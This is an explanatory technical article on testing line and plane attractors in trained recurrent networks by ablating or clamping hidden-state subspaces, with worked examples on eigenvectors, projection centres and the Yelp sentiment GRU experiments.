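# Ablating and clamping attractor subspaces in trained recurrent networks

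## Line attractors in trained recurrent networks and why they are tested by removal

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. This vector must hold anything the network needs from earlier in the sequence. When researchers train such a network on a task that requires a running total, such as judging how favourable a long review is, they often find that the hidden state moves along a line, or within a plane, and stays still when the input is irrelevant. The position along the line then appears to represent the running total.

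Finding out whether the network relies on that line requires a separate test, in which an experimenter intervenes on the line and measures the effect on the output. The experimenter can ablate the line, which means removing its direction from the hidden state while the network runs, or clamp it, which means holding the hidden state's position along it at a chosen value.

### The update, the readout and the fixed points

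Let h_t be the hidden state after step t, a vector of N numbers, and let x_t be the input at that step. One function F, with the same trained parameters throughout, produces each new state:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Architectures such as the vanilla recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU differ in the form of F. After the last step T, a linear readout turns the state into an output, y = w·h_T + b, where w is a vector of readout weights and b is a constant. In a two-class task, the sign of y is the decision. In a task with more classes, each class has its own weight vector.

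A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. The constant input is usually zero, so the condition is h* = F(h*, 0). Stable fixed points are easy to find, because a network left to run without input usually ends at one. Unstable ones need a search, and Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, supplied it. Their method treats the speed of the state as something to minimise. For a network that runs in discrete steps, the quantity is

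q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

which is the mean squared change per unit in one step. The trained weights stay as they are, and an optimiser adjusts h itself until q stops falling. Each run ends at a single point, so the search starts many times over, from states that the network passed through while doing its task. In one demonstration Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network to hold three independent bits and launched the search from 600 visited states. They obtained 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each setting of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles, which govern the switch from one memory to another.

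Only a true fixed point gives q = 0. The search can also settle at a slow point, where q is small but not zero, so researchers have to choose how small q must be for a point to count. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that such thresholds are subjective. How much this matters depends on the length of the task. At q = 10⁻⁸ a typical unit changes by about 0.0001 per step, or less than 0.02 over 175 steps even if every change is in the same direction.

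### Linearisation and time constants

Close to a fixed point the update is almost linear. Write Δh for the displacement of the state from h*. Then

Δh_t ≈ J Δh_{t−1} + J_in x_t

Here J is the recurrent Jacobian, the N-by-N matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and J_in is the corresponding matrix for the input. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. A displacement along that direction shrinks or grows by |λ| at every step, so after k steps a fraction |λ|^k of it remains. Setting |λ|^k equal to e^(−k/τ) gives the time constant of the mode:

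τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

For a decaying mode, this is the number of steps in which a displacement falls to about 37% of its size. It is 1.4 steps when |λ| = 0.5 and 9.5 when |λ| = 0.9. Values near 1 are the interesting ones because the decay is slow, taking about 100 steps at 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999. After 175 steps, a mode with |λ| = 0.99 has kept 17% of a displacement and a mode with |λ| = 0.999 has kept 84%. At exactly 1 nothing decays, and above 1 the displacement grows. Each mode also has a right eigenvector, which is the direction in which it moves the state, and a left eigenvector, whose dot product with the displacement gives the mode's amplitude. In a trained network the two directions usually differ.

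### Line and plane attractors

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states into which all nearby states eventually flow. In a line attractor, that set is a continuous row of fixed points. The state returns to the line if pushed off it, but stays at its new position if pushed along it. At every point on the line, one slow mode, with eigenvalue λ close to 1, points along the line, while all the other modes decay fast. A plane attractor has two slow modes.

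The smallest integrator stores one coordinate, x, and adds each input to it. (Here x is a component of the hidden state, not the input vector x_t used above.) If x starts at 0 and the inputs are +1, +2, −1 and +2, x becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 4. The readout passes x on unchanged, so the final output is 4, which is correct. Without input, every value of x is a fixed point, and the eigenvalue along x is exactly 1. Any other coordinates of the hidden state do not reach the readout, and they decay, which makes the line an attractor.

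An eigenvalue of exactly 1 is hard to achieve. Activity in each unit tends to decay, and as Khona and Fiete explain, feedback through the rest of the network must cancel that decay precisely along the line. If the eigenvalue is 0.9, the same four inputs produce 3.449 instead of 4, because the early ones have partly faded. Training brings the eigenvalue close to 1 but not exactly to it, so line attractors in trained networks are nearly always approximate.

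A network that has to keep more than one running total can use a plane instead of a line. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained networks to sort news articles into three classes. The hidden states filled a rough triangle, with its corners along the three readout vectors and two slow modes in its plane. Two dimensions are enough for three classes because only the relative scores matter, and in general N classes need N − 1. A network that predicted one to five stars for Yelp reviews also used a plane, with over 98% of the variance of its hidden states in two dimensions, although four might be expected from this rule. The two axes corresponded roughly to how positive a word is and how strong it is.

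### The sentiment networks of 2019

That work extended an earlier, simpler case. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four architectures to label reviews from Yelp, the IMDB film review dataset and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. Their worked example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

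Across 1,000 test reviews, the top two to three principal components (the orthogonal directions of greatest variance) accounted for about 90% of the variance of the trained network's hidden state. An untrained network's hidden states on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions. In the trained network, positive words moved the state towards one end of the small region it occupied, negative words moved it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

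If a line attractor produces this behavior, the network should have a row of fixed points near the states it visits. The researchers found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, which lay along a one-dimensional curve whose main direction aligned with the readout weights. Other thresholds gave similar results. When they started the network from a random visited state and gave it no input, its state settled within a few steps.

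The slowest mode at the fixed points had a time constant, calculated from its eigenvalue, of around 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word), and the next two had time constants of around 100. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so the slowest mode still holds most of the first sentence's contribution at the end. The slowest mode's right eigenvector pointed along the row of fixed points, and its left eigenvector separated positive words from negative ones. A positive word therefore pushes the state a little way along the line, the push persists to the end of the review, and the readout measures the final position.

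The same arrangement appeared across nearly all the architectures and datasets, though the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. It amounts to counting good and bad words, which is plausible given the test scores. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 93.4% on Yelp against 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB it beat all four recurrent networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues noted that counting cannot handle "not bad" and that they had probably missed some of the relevant dynamics.

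### Why this evidence is observational

All of these measurements describe the network as it normally runs. The 2019 study did not remove the line and test the classifier again. Its closest test replaced the LSTM's entire update with a linearised version. This came within about 10% of the true next state over a single step, but it classified whole reviews much worse, presumably because small errors accumulated. The result shows a limit of linearisation but provides very little evidence about whether the LSTM relied on the line to classify reviews.

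Some of the findings would look much the same in a network that made no use of the line. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so in any network that can do the task, final states that lead to opposite decisions must vary along the readout vector w. Principal components are also ranked by variance, which need not match how strongly each one affects the output. A direction with 1% of the variance can move the output as far as one with 81% if its readout weight is nine times larger.

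The time constants are harder to dismiss because they come from the network's own equations. But other modes could also carry information to the end of a review. A word in the middle of a 175-word review is about 87 words from the end, and a mode with a time constant of 100 tokens still retains about 42% of that word's effect by then. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expected several modes to contribute but studied only the slowest one.

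A newer experiment shows that a high decoding score is a poor guide to what a removal will do. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten networks on a task with noisy motion and colour evidence, in which a context signal determines which of the two to report. They used linear regression to find the axis of the hidden state that best predicted each variable, with R² (the share of variance explained) at 0.77 for motion, 0.76 for colour and above 0.999 for context. Removing any one of these axes at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, even though context could be decoded almost perfectly from its axis. By contrast, removing a 15-dimensional motion subspace that they had optimised for the task cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. The single axes came from regression and not from a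 fixed-point search, so the result is not direct evidence against the 2019 line attractor.

A network can also integrate without a line attractor. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues built two integrators by hand, one a true line attractor and the other a feedforward chain, which passes the signal from one activity pattern to the next. The chain has no slow mode, because every eigenvalue of its connection matrix is zero. Both solved the task. When the researchers fitted a small linear model to recordings of 5% of the neurons, both circuits appeared to be line attractors, with the slowest time constant more than 64 times the next. Anyone working with an artificial network can avoid this mistake, since they can see every unit and compute the exact Jacobian. But because a chain can also integrate,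 integration alone doesn't show that a network has a line attractor.

Khona and Fiete treat low dimensionality and a quick return after a disturbance as necessary but not sufficient signs of an attractor, because a circuit that merely receives a low-dimensional signal from elsewhere will show both. They give more weight to whether the same states persist across many conditions, including when the input that normally drives them is removed.

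Changing a network's inputs can identify the computation it performs, but doesn't locate that computation in the hidden state. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes agents that stop at a location on a simulated track, which they could do either by timing or by integrating their speed. Tests at half and double the usual speeds pointed to integration.

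Locating a line attractor requires changing the network's state directly. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) simulated three accounts of decision-making: decay towards a single point, integration along a line, and a choice between two wells. Without intervention, such systems can produce indistinguishable trajectories. The researchers set individual coordinates to fixed values at random moments and fitted models to the data. A nonlinear model recovered the correct flow for all three systems, whereas a linear one merged the two wells into one. These were two-dimensional simulations under idealised conditions, but the reason for intervening is the same in a network of hundreds of units.

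### What removal should show

Neuroscientists have long had a version of this test. Khona and Fiete report that blocking synapses with drugs in the brain circuit that holds the eyes still weakens the circuit's feedback, which shortens its time constant and makes the integrator leaky. In an artificial network, the experimenter can be much more selective and remove one direction out of hundreds.

If the network keeps its total on the line, removing the line's direction at every step erases the total as fast as the inputs build it up. The output should then stop depending on the early inputs, and a two-class network's accuracy should drop to roughly chance. Removing a comparable direction elsewhere should have little effect on accuracy. Moving the state along the line should change the output by an amount predictable from the readout weights. If the line is instead a by-product, removing it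 should barely change accuracy.

Suppose the integrator has a second coordinate, c, that sums the same inputs, and the readout uses c instead of x. Both coordinates run through 1, 3, 2 and 4. An observer can decode the total from x without error, and x still has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. But erasing x leaves the output at 4, whereas the same erasure loses the total in the original integrator, where the readout uses x.

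Real results are usually more ambiguous. If the readout averages x and c, erasing x halves the output to 2, and a test that scores only the sign of the answer will show no effect. A null result may therefore mean that the network holds a second copy. A collapse in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because removing a component may put the hidden state somewhere the network never goes in normal operation, where training has not constrained what F does.

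## Choosing the directions to remove

Before removing an attractor, an experimenter has to describe it as a set of directions in the hidden state. These directions become the columns of a matrix U, which has one row per unit. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so UUᵀh is the part of the hidden state h that lies in the chosen subspace, and (I − UUᵀ)h is what remains after removing that part. A line attractor should need one column and a plane attractor two.

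There are four common ways to find U: principal components of the fixed points, principal components of the activity during the task, regression on a task variable, and eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian. These methods can give different directions for the same network, and removing the wrong ones may leave the memory intact.

### Principal components

The most direct method is to find the fixed points and take the direction along which they are most spread out. Maheswaranathan and colleagues described the line in their Yelp network this way. The axis shows where the network can hold a state without input. Its accuracy depends on the search, which may miss the ends of the line if it starts from too few extreme reviews. The method also leaves out states that the network only passes through, because they are not fixed points.

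Principal components of task activity can be computed without searching for fixed points. The researcher runs the network on test data, collects the hidden states and keeps the directions with the most variance. In the Yelp LSTM, these directions also captured a very high share of the variance of the fixed points, so they nearly matched the directions fitted to the fixed points. This method may miss a direction that has little variance but matters a great deal.

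Negation is an example. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews and found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the hidden state off the line attractor. The state returns within 5 to 10 steps, and until it does, the network responds differently to the words that follow. The top two principal components of the activity do not contain these excursions. The researchers found them by measuring how much the input Jacobian J_in changes after each of the 10,000 most common words. A few words, including "not", "never" and "definitely", produced large changes.

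They then computed principal components perpendicular to the line, using only the states that follow such words. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance, and removing the hidden state's projection onto the resulting subspace disrupted the network's handling of context. So principal component analysis can identify a brief, low-variance mechanism, but the researcher has to know which moments to look at.

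Variance is also a poor guide to which dimensions of the recurrent weights matter for performance. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit networks to add up one of two noisy inputs, with a context signal indicating which one. They rebuilt one network's recurrent weight matrix from its highest-variance dimensions and needed 88 of them to bring the error down to four times the original, their threshold for restored performance. Adding a dimension sometimes made performance worse. For example, on one type of trial, the network reached the right answer with 60 dimensions but the wrong one with 61.

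Krause and colleagues then ranked dimensions by how much removing each one from the weights changed the network's next state. With this ranking, 15 dimensions were enough. They measured the changes at states the network visits during the task, and the ranking was much less useful when they used random states instead. These are dimensions of the weight matrix, so 15 is not an estimate of how many columns U needs. But ranking directions by their effect on the dynamics should apply to U as well.

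### Regression on a task variable

Regression starts from a guess about what variable the network is tracking, such as the running total. The researcher records that variable alongside the hidden state and fits a linear relation between them. The fitted weights, one per unit, give the axis. This worked well in the networks of *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017), whose recurrent connections feed activity back along a single vector, m. The choice axis that regression found was highly correlated with m.

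But regression finds a direction that correlates with the variable, and the network may compute the variable along a different one. For example, Saha and colleagues removed the context axis to little effect.

*eLife* published a similar objection in its reviews of Kim, Chow and Averbeck's *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*. In the task, one of two options is rewarded more often, and the better option switches at an unannounced point. The researchers used regression to find an axis that tracked the probability of a reversal, both in monkeys' prefrontal cortex and in trained recurrent networks.

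One reviewer objected that this axis may not be the dimension along which the network computes the probability. Because the network is artificial, the reviewer said, researchers could derive that dimension from the update itself, using the Jacobian with respect to the input when the input arrives and the Jacobian with respect to the state while the network relaxes. Another reviewer objected to analysing the axis on its own, because activity along it and activity in the rest of the hidden state affect each other. This reviewer said the analysis should start in the full space and project onto the axis afterwards. Kim and colleagues accepted that regression may have a limited ability to isolate the right subspace, and left other methods to future work.

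Kim and colleagues pushed the activity of 40 trained networks along the axis, against it or in a random direction before the networks made their choice. Pushing against the axis delayed the reversal and pushing along it brought the reversal forward, both significantly more than a random push did. The axis therefore influences the choice, but this does not establish that the network stores the probability along it, as the eigenvectors of the Jacobian show.

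### Left and right eigenvectors

Take a displacement Δh from a fixed point. If the recurrent Jacobian J has a full set of eigenvectors, then

Δh = Σₐ rₐ (lₐ·Δh)

where rₐ and lₐ are the right and left eigenvectors of mode a, scaled so that lₐ·rₐ = 1. The dot product of lₐ with every other mode's right eigenvector is zero, so lₐ·Δh is the amplitude of mode a alone. After k steps without input, the displacement is

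JᵏΔh = Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (lₐ·Δh)

In a line attractor, λ₁ is close to 1 and the other terms fade, which leaves r₁(l₁·Δh). The network therefore stores the value l₁·Δh along the direction r₁. If J is symmetric, l₁ and r₁ point the same way, but there is no reason to expect training to produce a symmetric J. Principal components of the fixed points estimate r₁ but contain no information about l₁.

The left eigenvector determines which inputs the network stores. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes a network that receives a motion signal and a colour signal and has to integrate only one of them. Its selection vector, which has the role of l₁, is nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant signal, so that signal can move the hidden state but adds almost nothing to the stored value.

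J differs from one fixed point to the next, so an eigenvector chosen for U at one end of the line may not fit the other end. The researcher can collect eigenvectors at many fixed points and take their principal components, which is close to how Krause and colleagues combined their dimensions across states. The researcher also has to decide how many modes to include. The Yelp LSTM had three slow modes, and removing only the slowest would leave the other two. A feedforward chain like the one Qian and colleagues built has no slow modes.

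### Orthogonal and oblique removal

A two-unit linear network shows how much the choice between l and r can matter. Let

J = [[1, 1], [0, 0.5]]

and suppose that there is no input. At each step the second coordinate adds itself to the first and then halves. The slow mode has an eigenvalue of 1, with r = (1, 0) and l = (1, 2), so the line attractor is the horizontal axis.

If the network starts at (3, 1), its position along the axis is 3, but the stored value is l·h = 3 + 2 = 5, where the 2 comes from the off-axis coordinate. The next states are (4, 0.5) and (4.5, 0.25), and the network settles at (5, 0).

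Orthogonal removal of r subtracts r(r·h), which is (3, 0), and leaves (0, 1). If the readout takes the first coordinate, the output is now zero. But l·(0, 1) = 2, so the network moves through (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.25) and settles at (2, 0). An experimenter who measures the output immediately would conclude that the memory had been completely removed, even though 40% of the total later returns to the line.

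Oblique removal applies the matrix I − rlᵀ instead. It subtracts r(l·h) = (5, 0) and leaves (−2, 1). The stored value is now −2 + 2 = 0. The state then passes through (−1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25) and decays to zero.

We can also remove l orthogonally by subtracting l(l·h)/‖l‖² from h. Here this subtracts (1, 2) and leaves (2, −1), so the stored value is again zero.

| Removal, applied once | State afterwards | Stored value | Amplitude of the fast mode | Distance moved |
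|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, along r | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Oblique, I − rlᵀ | (−2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Orthogonal, along l | (2, −1) | 0 | −1 | 2.2 |

Oblique removal changes only the mode it targets, but it moves the state furthest. Removing l also erases the stored value and moves the state less, but it changes the fast mode. The distance is harmless in a linear network, but in a trained network a large move is more likely to take the state into a region it does not normally visit.

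Orthogonal removal of r also erases the memory if the experimenter repeats it at every step. The first removal leaves (0, 1), which the network updates to (1, 0.5). The second removal leaves (0, 0.5), and the third leaves (0, 0.25). The stored value falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 because the experimenter deletes each contribution as it reaches the line. In any linear network, removing an exact right eigenvector at every step eliminates its mode and leaves the other eigenvalues unchanged. Information can then last only as long as the next-slowest mode, which is around 100 tokens in the Yelp LSTM.

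Pushing along a regression axis gives only weak evidence about storage, as the same network shows. A push v changes the stored value by l·v, so the push (0, 1) adds 2 to the stored value even though it is perpendicular to the line. The reversal-learning axis could therefore have steered the networks' choices just because it overlapped with a left eigenvector.

### Removing single modes in a toy language

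Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used left eigenvectors to choose what to remove from a GRU trained on an invented language. The language has ordinary words worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, an intensifier ("extremely") that doubles the value of the next word, and a negator ("not") that reverses the sign of the next four words. The network had to output the running total after every word of a 50-word review. It learned to do this with a line attractor that has one eigenvalue very close to 1.

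As in the Yelp network, the two modifiers pushed the state off the line. The deflection lasted one step for "extremely" and four for "not", which matches how long each word's effect lasts. To find the modes responsible, the researchers computed J at the fixed point nearest to the state after each modifier and measured the angle between the deflection and every left eigenvector. Among the isolated modes, a very fast one had the smallest angle for "extremely" and an oscillating one had the smallest for "not". An oscillating mode has a pair of complex eigenvectors that together span a plane, so the researchers always removed both.

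They took the state just after the modifier, removed its component along a left eigenvector once, and gave the network another word. Removing the component along eigenvector 99 abolished the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and removing the components along eigenvectors 69 and 70 abolished the effect of "not" on a "bad" that came a few words later. A single removal can be enough because removing the component along a left eigenvector l sets the amplitude of its mode to zero, as in the last row of the table.

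Other methods would probably have missed these modes. The modes decay, so they do not appear as a spread of fixed points, and ranking by time constant would put eigenvector 99 near the bottom. Selection may have influenced the result, because the researchers removed every left eigenvector in turn and ranked them by the size of the effect. But they also identified the same modes by angle, which does not depend on the output. The demonstration is still narrow, as it covers one small language and reports the removals for only one target word.

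### Curved attractors

A flat subspace may not fit a curved attractor. The fixed points of the Yelp LSTM lay along a curve, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues used locally linear embedding, a method that follows curved sets of points, to assign each one a coordinate between −1 and 1. The coordinate gives a state's position on the curve, but it is not a direction that can be projected out.

The reviewer who questioned the regression axis in the reversal-learning paper pointed to an earlier study of a similar task, in which the network's states formed a V. A V is a bent line, so it may well be a line attractor, but regression on the probability of reversal would find only its second principal component.

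To see what goes wrong, suppose that the network stores a number s, spread evenly between −1 and 1, at the point (s, |s|). Each method of finding a single direction then fails differently:

- The first principal component is horizontal and holds 80% of the variance. Removing it leaves |s|, so the network loses the sign of the number but keeps its size.
- Regression on a variable that depends only on |s| gives the vertical axis. Removing that leaves s itself, and the memory is complete.
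- The right eigenvector on the right-hand arm points along that arm. Removing it collapses the right arm to a point but leaves the left arm untouched, because the two arms are perpendicular.

Removing both dimensions erases s entirely, along with anything else the network stores in the same plane. A flat projection can also cause damage by moving the state off the curve.

A subspace may also be valid for only part of a trial. Kim and colleagues found that activity along their axis was stationary at the start of a trial and returned after small deviations, as a line attractor requires. Once the cue to choose appeared, the activity moved substantially. Directions derived from the stationary period might therefore be the wrong ones to remove while the network is choosing.

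### Memories stored by magnitude

In some networks, several items share the same directions and differ only in scale. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The smallest networks appeared to give each token a direction that was the same at every position, and to record the position by scaling the token's vector.

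Decimal numbers work in much the same way. The sequence 3, 7, 2 can be stored as 3.72, with all three digits on one axis. Removing the axis deletes the whole sequence, and no choice of direction deletes only the 7, although subtracting 0.3 changes the 7 to a 4. A reader can recover the sequence by repeatedly taking the leading digit, subtracting it and rescaling the remainder. The GRU does something similar when it repeats the tokens. It outputs the token with the largest scale, receives it back as the next input and subtracts it, which leaves the next-largest dominant.

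Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of editing the stored sequence. In the first, they searched for a separate linear subspace for each position and swapped its contents between two sequences. In the second, they searched for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. In the third, they replaced a token by adding a scaled difference,

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (x̂ − x)

where x and x̂ are learned vectors for the old and new tokens, s_j is a set of scales that depends on the position j, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors unit by unit. An edit succeeded if the network then produced the intended sequence.

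| Hidden units | Accuracy on the task | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 48 and 64 units solved the task, but neither subspace method could edit their memories. Because the search could have missed a subspace that was there, the researchers also ran it on small networks that did not receive their own output back as input, and it succeeded. The scaling also mattered. Holding the learned dependence on position fixed reduced the third method's accuracy in the 64-unit network from 87% to 21%.

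The scaled difference also worked in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone is not evidence of magnitude coding. The argument for magnitude coding in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear methods. Small networks may use magnitude coding because they have too few units for separate position subspaces. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, which cannot all have independent directions among 64 units, but magnitude coding needs only 30 directions.

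In a network like this, removing a token's direction would affect that token at every position, and removing the subspace that holds the tokens would delete the whole sequence. An experimenter could therefore show that the subspace matters but could not remove a single item. The evidence for this coding comes from small GRUs on one artificial task, and Csordás and colleagues do not know whether larger networks or more realistic tasks produce it. A line attractor that holds a single running total avoids the problem of isolating one item because it stores only one number.

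## Projecting the subspace out of the hidden state

Once an experimenter has chosen U, removing the subspace takes one extra operation per step. After each update, the experimenter replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = c + (I − UUᵀ)(h − c)

and passes h′ on to the next step. The vector c is a reference state, the centre of the projection. The formula measures the displacement of h from c, deletes the part of it that lies in the subspace, and adds c back. A program does not need to build the N-by-N matrix. It can compute the coordinates a = Uᵀ(h − c) and subtract Ua from h, which for a line attractor means one dot product and one subtraction.

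After the replacement, Uᵀh′ = Uᵀc at every step, regardless of the input. The replacement leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Projecting out the subspace is therefore a form of clamping in which the centre c determines the value.

### Choosing the centre

The simplest centre is the origin, which reduces the formula to h − UUᵀh, but zero has no special meaning in a trained network. Suppose the coordinate along a line attractor runs from 4 to 10 during the task, with a mean of 7, and the output is the coordinate minus 7. Projecting about the origin sets the coordinate to 0, which is outside its normal range, and the output is −7 for every review. Projecting about the mean state sets the coordinate to 7, and the output is 0. Both projections remove the total, so the network should score about 50% on a balanced two-class test.

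The mean state may not lie on the attractor, though. In the V-shaped memory described earlier, which stores a number s at (s, |s|), the mean is (0, 0.5), in the gap between the two arms. If the experimenter removes both dimensions about that point, the network's dynamics will pull the state towards the V at every step and the projection will return it to the mean. A fixed point such as the corner of the V avoids this conflict, because the network stays there without input. The experimenter then has to choose which stored value to impose. A point where the readout is neutral is a natural choice, and repeating the removal at several points shows whether the result depends on that choice.

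### When to remove it

The one-coordinate integrator shows how much the timing matters. Its inputs are +1, +2, −1 and +2, and its readout is x.

| When the removal happens | x carried forward after each input | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 4 |
| Once, after the second input | 1, 0, −1, 1 | 1 |
| Every step, before the readout | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Every step, after the readout | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
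| Only in the copy sent to the readout | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0 |

A single removal deletes what the network has stored so far, and the output becomes the sum of the inputs that follow. Removal at every step also prevents new inputs from accumulating. If the readout acts before the removal, it still receives the newest input, which here is +2. A test that scored only the sign of the output would count outputs of both 1 and 2 as correct. In the last row, the output is zero even though the total is intact. So when a removal affects what the readout receives, a collapse in the output does not by itself show where the network stores its total.

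After a single removal, the rest of the state can refill the subspace at the next step. Close to a fixed point, the matrix UᵀJ(I − UUᵀ), where J is the recurrent Jacobian, determines how much returns. If the matrix is zero, nothing returns. This is always the case when U is a left eigenvector. In the two-unit network used earlier to compare orthogonal and oblique removal, U was the right eigenvector (1, 0), the matrix was nonzero, and part of the memory returned. An experimenter can compute this matrix before the ablation to decide whether one removal is enough.

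### Which state to edit in an LSTM

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a hidden state h and a memory m, often called the cell state. It updates them as

m_t = f_t ⊙ m_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(m_t)

where g_t is new content and f_t, i_t and o_t are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much passes through. The readout and the next step's gates use h. Aitken and colleagues count both vectors as the network's state, which gives their LSTMs for natural text 512 dimensions, 256 from each.

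Editing h alone may achieve very little. For example, if a single unit's gates all stay at 1 and its memory is 1, then h = tanh(1) = 0.76. If the experimenter sets h to zero and the next input adds 0.5, the memory becomes 1.5 and h becomes 0.91, the same values as without the edit. Editing m alone after the update has a smaller flaw. The network has already computed h from the old memory, so the readout and gates use that value for one more step.

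One solution is to edit m and recompute h from it. Another is to stack the two vectors and find U in the combined space. Entries of h always lie between −1 and 1 while entries of m can grow larger, so principal components of the stacked vector will tend to weight m more heavily than h unless the researcher rescales m. A GRU is easier to work with because it has only one state vector.

### The modifier subspace

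Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used projection at every step on their Yelp GRU. Shuffling the words of each test review had lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 points, so it must use word order, which plain counting along a line attractor would ignore. Shuffling lowered accuracy by a similar amount in their other gated networks but not in the vanilla network.

Their explanation is that words such as "not" briefly push the state off the line. The input Jacobian J_in is different there, so "good" has a weaker or opposite effect after "not".

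The researchers counted a word as a modifier if it changed J_in by more than 0.1 in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). They chose this threshold arbitrarily but report that the results are not very sensitive to it. The modifiers include "very", as expected, but also "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

These words push the state into a subspace called the modifier subspace. Negators lie in one part of its main plane and intensifiers in another. The state returns to the line with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second.

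Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also fitted a formula for the change in J_in:

J_in(h) ≈ J_in(h*) + Σₚ (vₚ·(h − h*)) Aₚ

Here h* is a point on the line, vₚ is a direction in the modifier subspace, and Aₚ is a fixed matrix that describes how displacement along vₚ changes the effect of each word. One term captured 83% of the variation across modifier words, two captured 96%, and three 98%.

A simplified case with one term shows what removing the subspace should do. Suppose "good" adds 1 to the output when the state is on the line, and each unit of displacement along v subtracts 1 from this effect. If "not" displaces the state by +2, "good" contributes 1 − 2 = −1. If "extremely" displaces it by −1, "good" contributes 1 + 1 = 2. Projecting out v resets the displacement to zero, so "good" contributes 1 in both "not good" and "extremely good".

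### What the Yelp removals found

In the main experiment, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed three dimensions of the modifier subspace from the hidden state at every step. They first tried this on three short reviews: "This movie is awesome. I like it.", a version with "not" and "don't", and a version with "extremely" and "definitely". The intact GRU responded differently to each. After the removal, its three trajectories collapsed together, but its basic integration of positive and negative words continued. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace did not affect the trajectories.

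The pattern was the same on the full test set. Removing the random subspace had a negligible effect on accuracy, whereas removing the modifier subspace lowered it by roughly 4 points, about as much as shuffling the words did.

The readout weights align with the line, and the modifier subspace is perpendicular to it, so removing the subspace takes little or nothing directly from the readout. This loss must therefore come mainly from a change in how later words move the state. The researchers do not specify the centre of the projection, but the choice matters less than usual here. All points on a straight line have the same coordinates in a perpendicular subspace, so projecting about the origin would shift them all equally, and any such shift evidently left integration working.

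The size of the loss is harder to explain. The GRU scored 95.84% and a bag-of-words model scored 93.57%, so context should add about 2.3 points. Yet removing context lowered the GRU's accuracy to roughly 92%, below the bag-of-words model. This may be because the GRU learned its word weights together with the modifiers, whereas a bag-of-words model learns weights that partly compensate for not having them.

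The projection and shuffling may cause different mistakes even though their results match. In a shuffled review, the network applies "not" to the wrong words, whereas the projection stops "not" from affecting any words. Comparing the individual reviews that each intervention changes would show how much the two sets overlap.

In a second experiment, the researchers projected two dimensions of the modifier subspace out of the GRU's initial state only, then let the network run normally. This initial state, learned in training, was far from the line and had a large component in the modifier subspace. It acted like "extremely", giving extra weight to the first words of a review. The projection reduced test accuracy by 0.17% (68 reviews) and training accuracy by 0.23% (1,150 reviews). Removing a random two-dimensional subspace did not affect accuracy.

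These effects are small, and the test figure is weak evidence by itself. If the removal had changed 2,000 test answers at random, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, a net difference of around 45 would be typical. The training figure comes from about 500,000 reviews and is much harder to attribute to chance.

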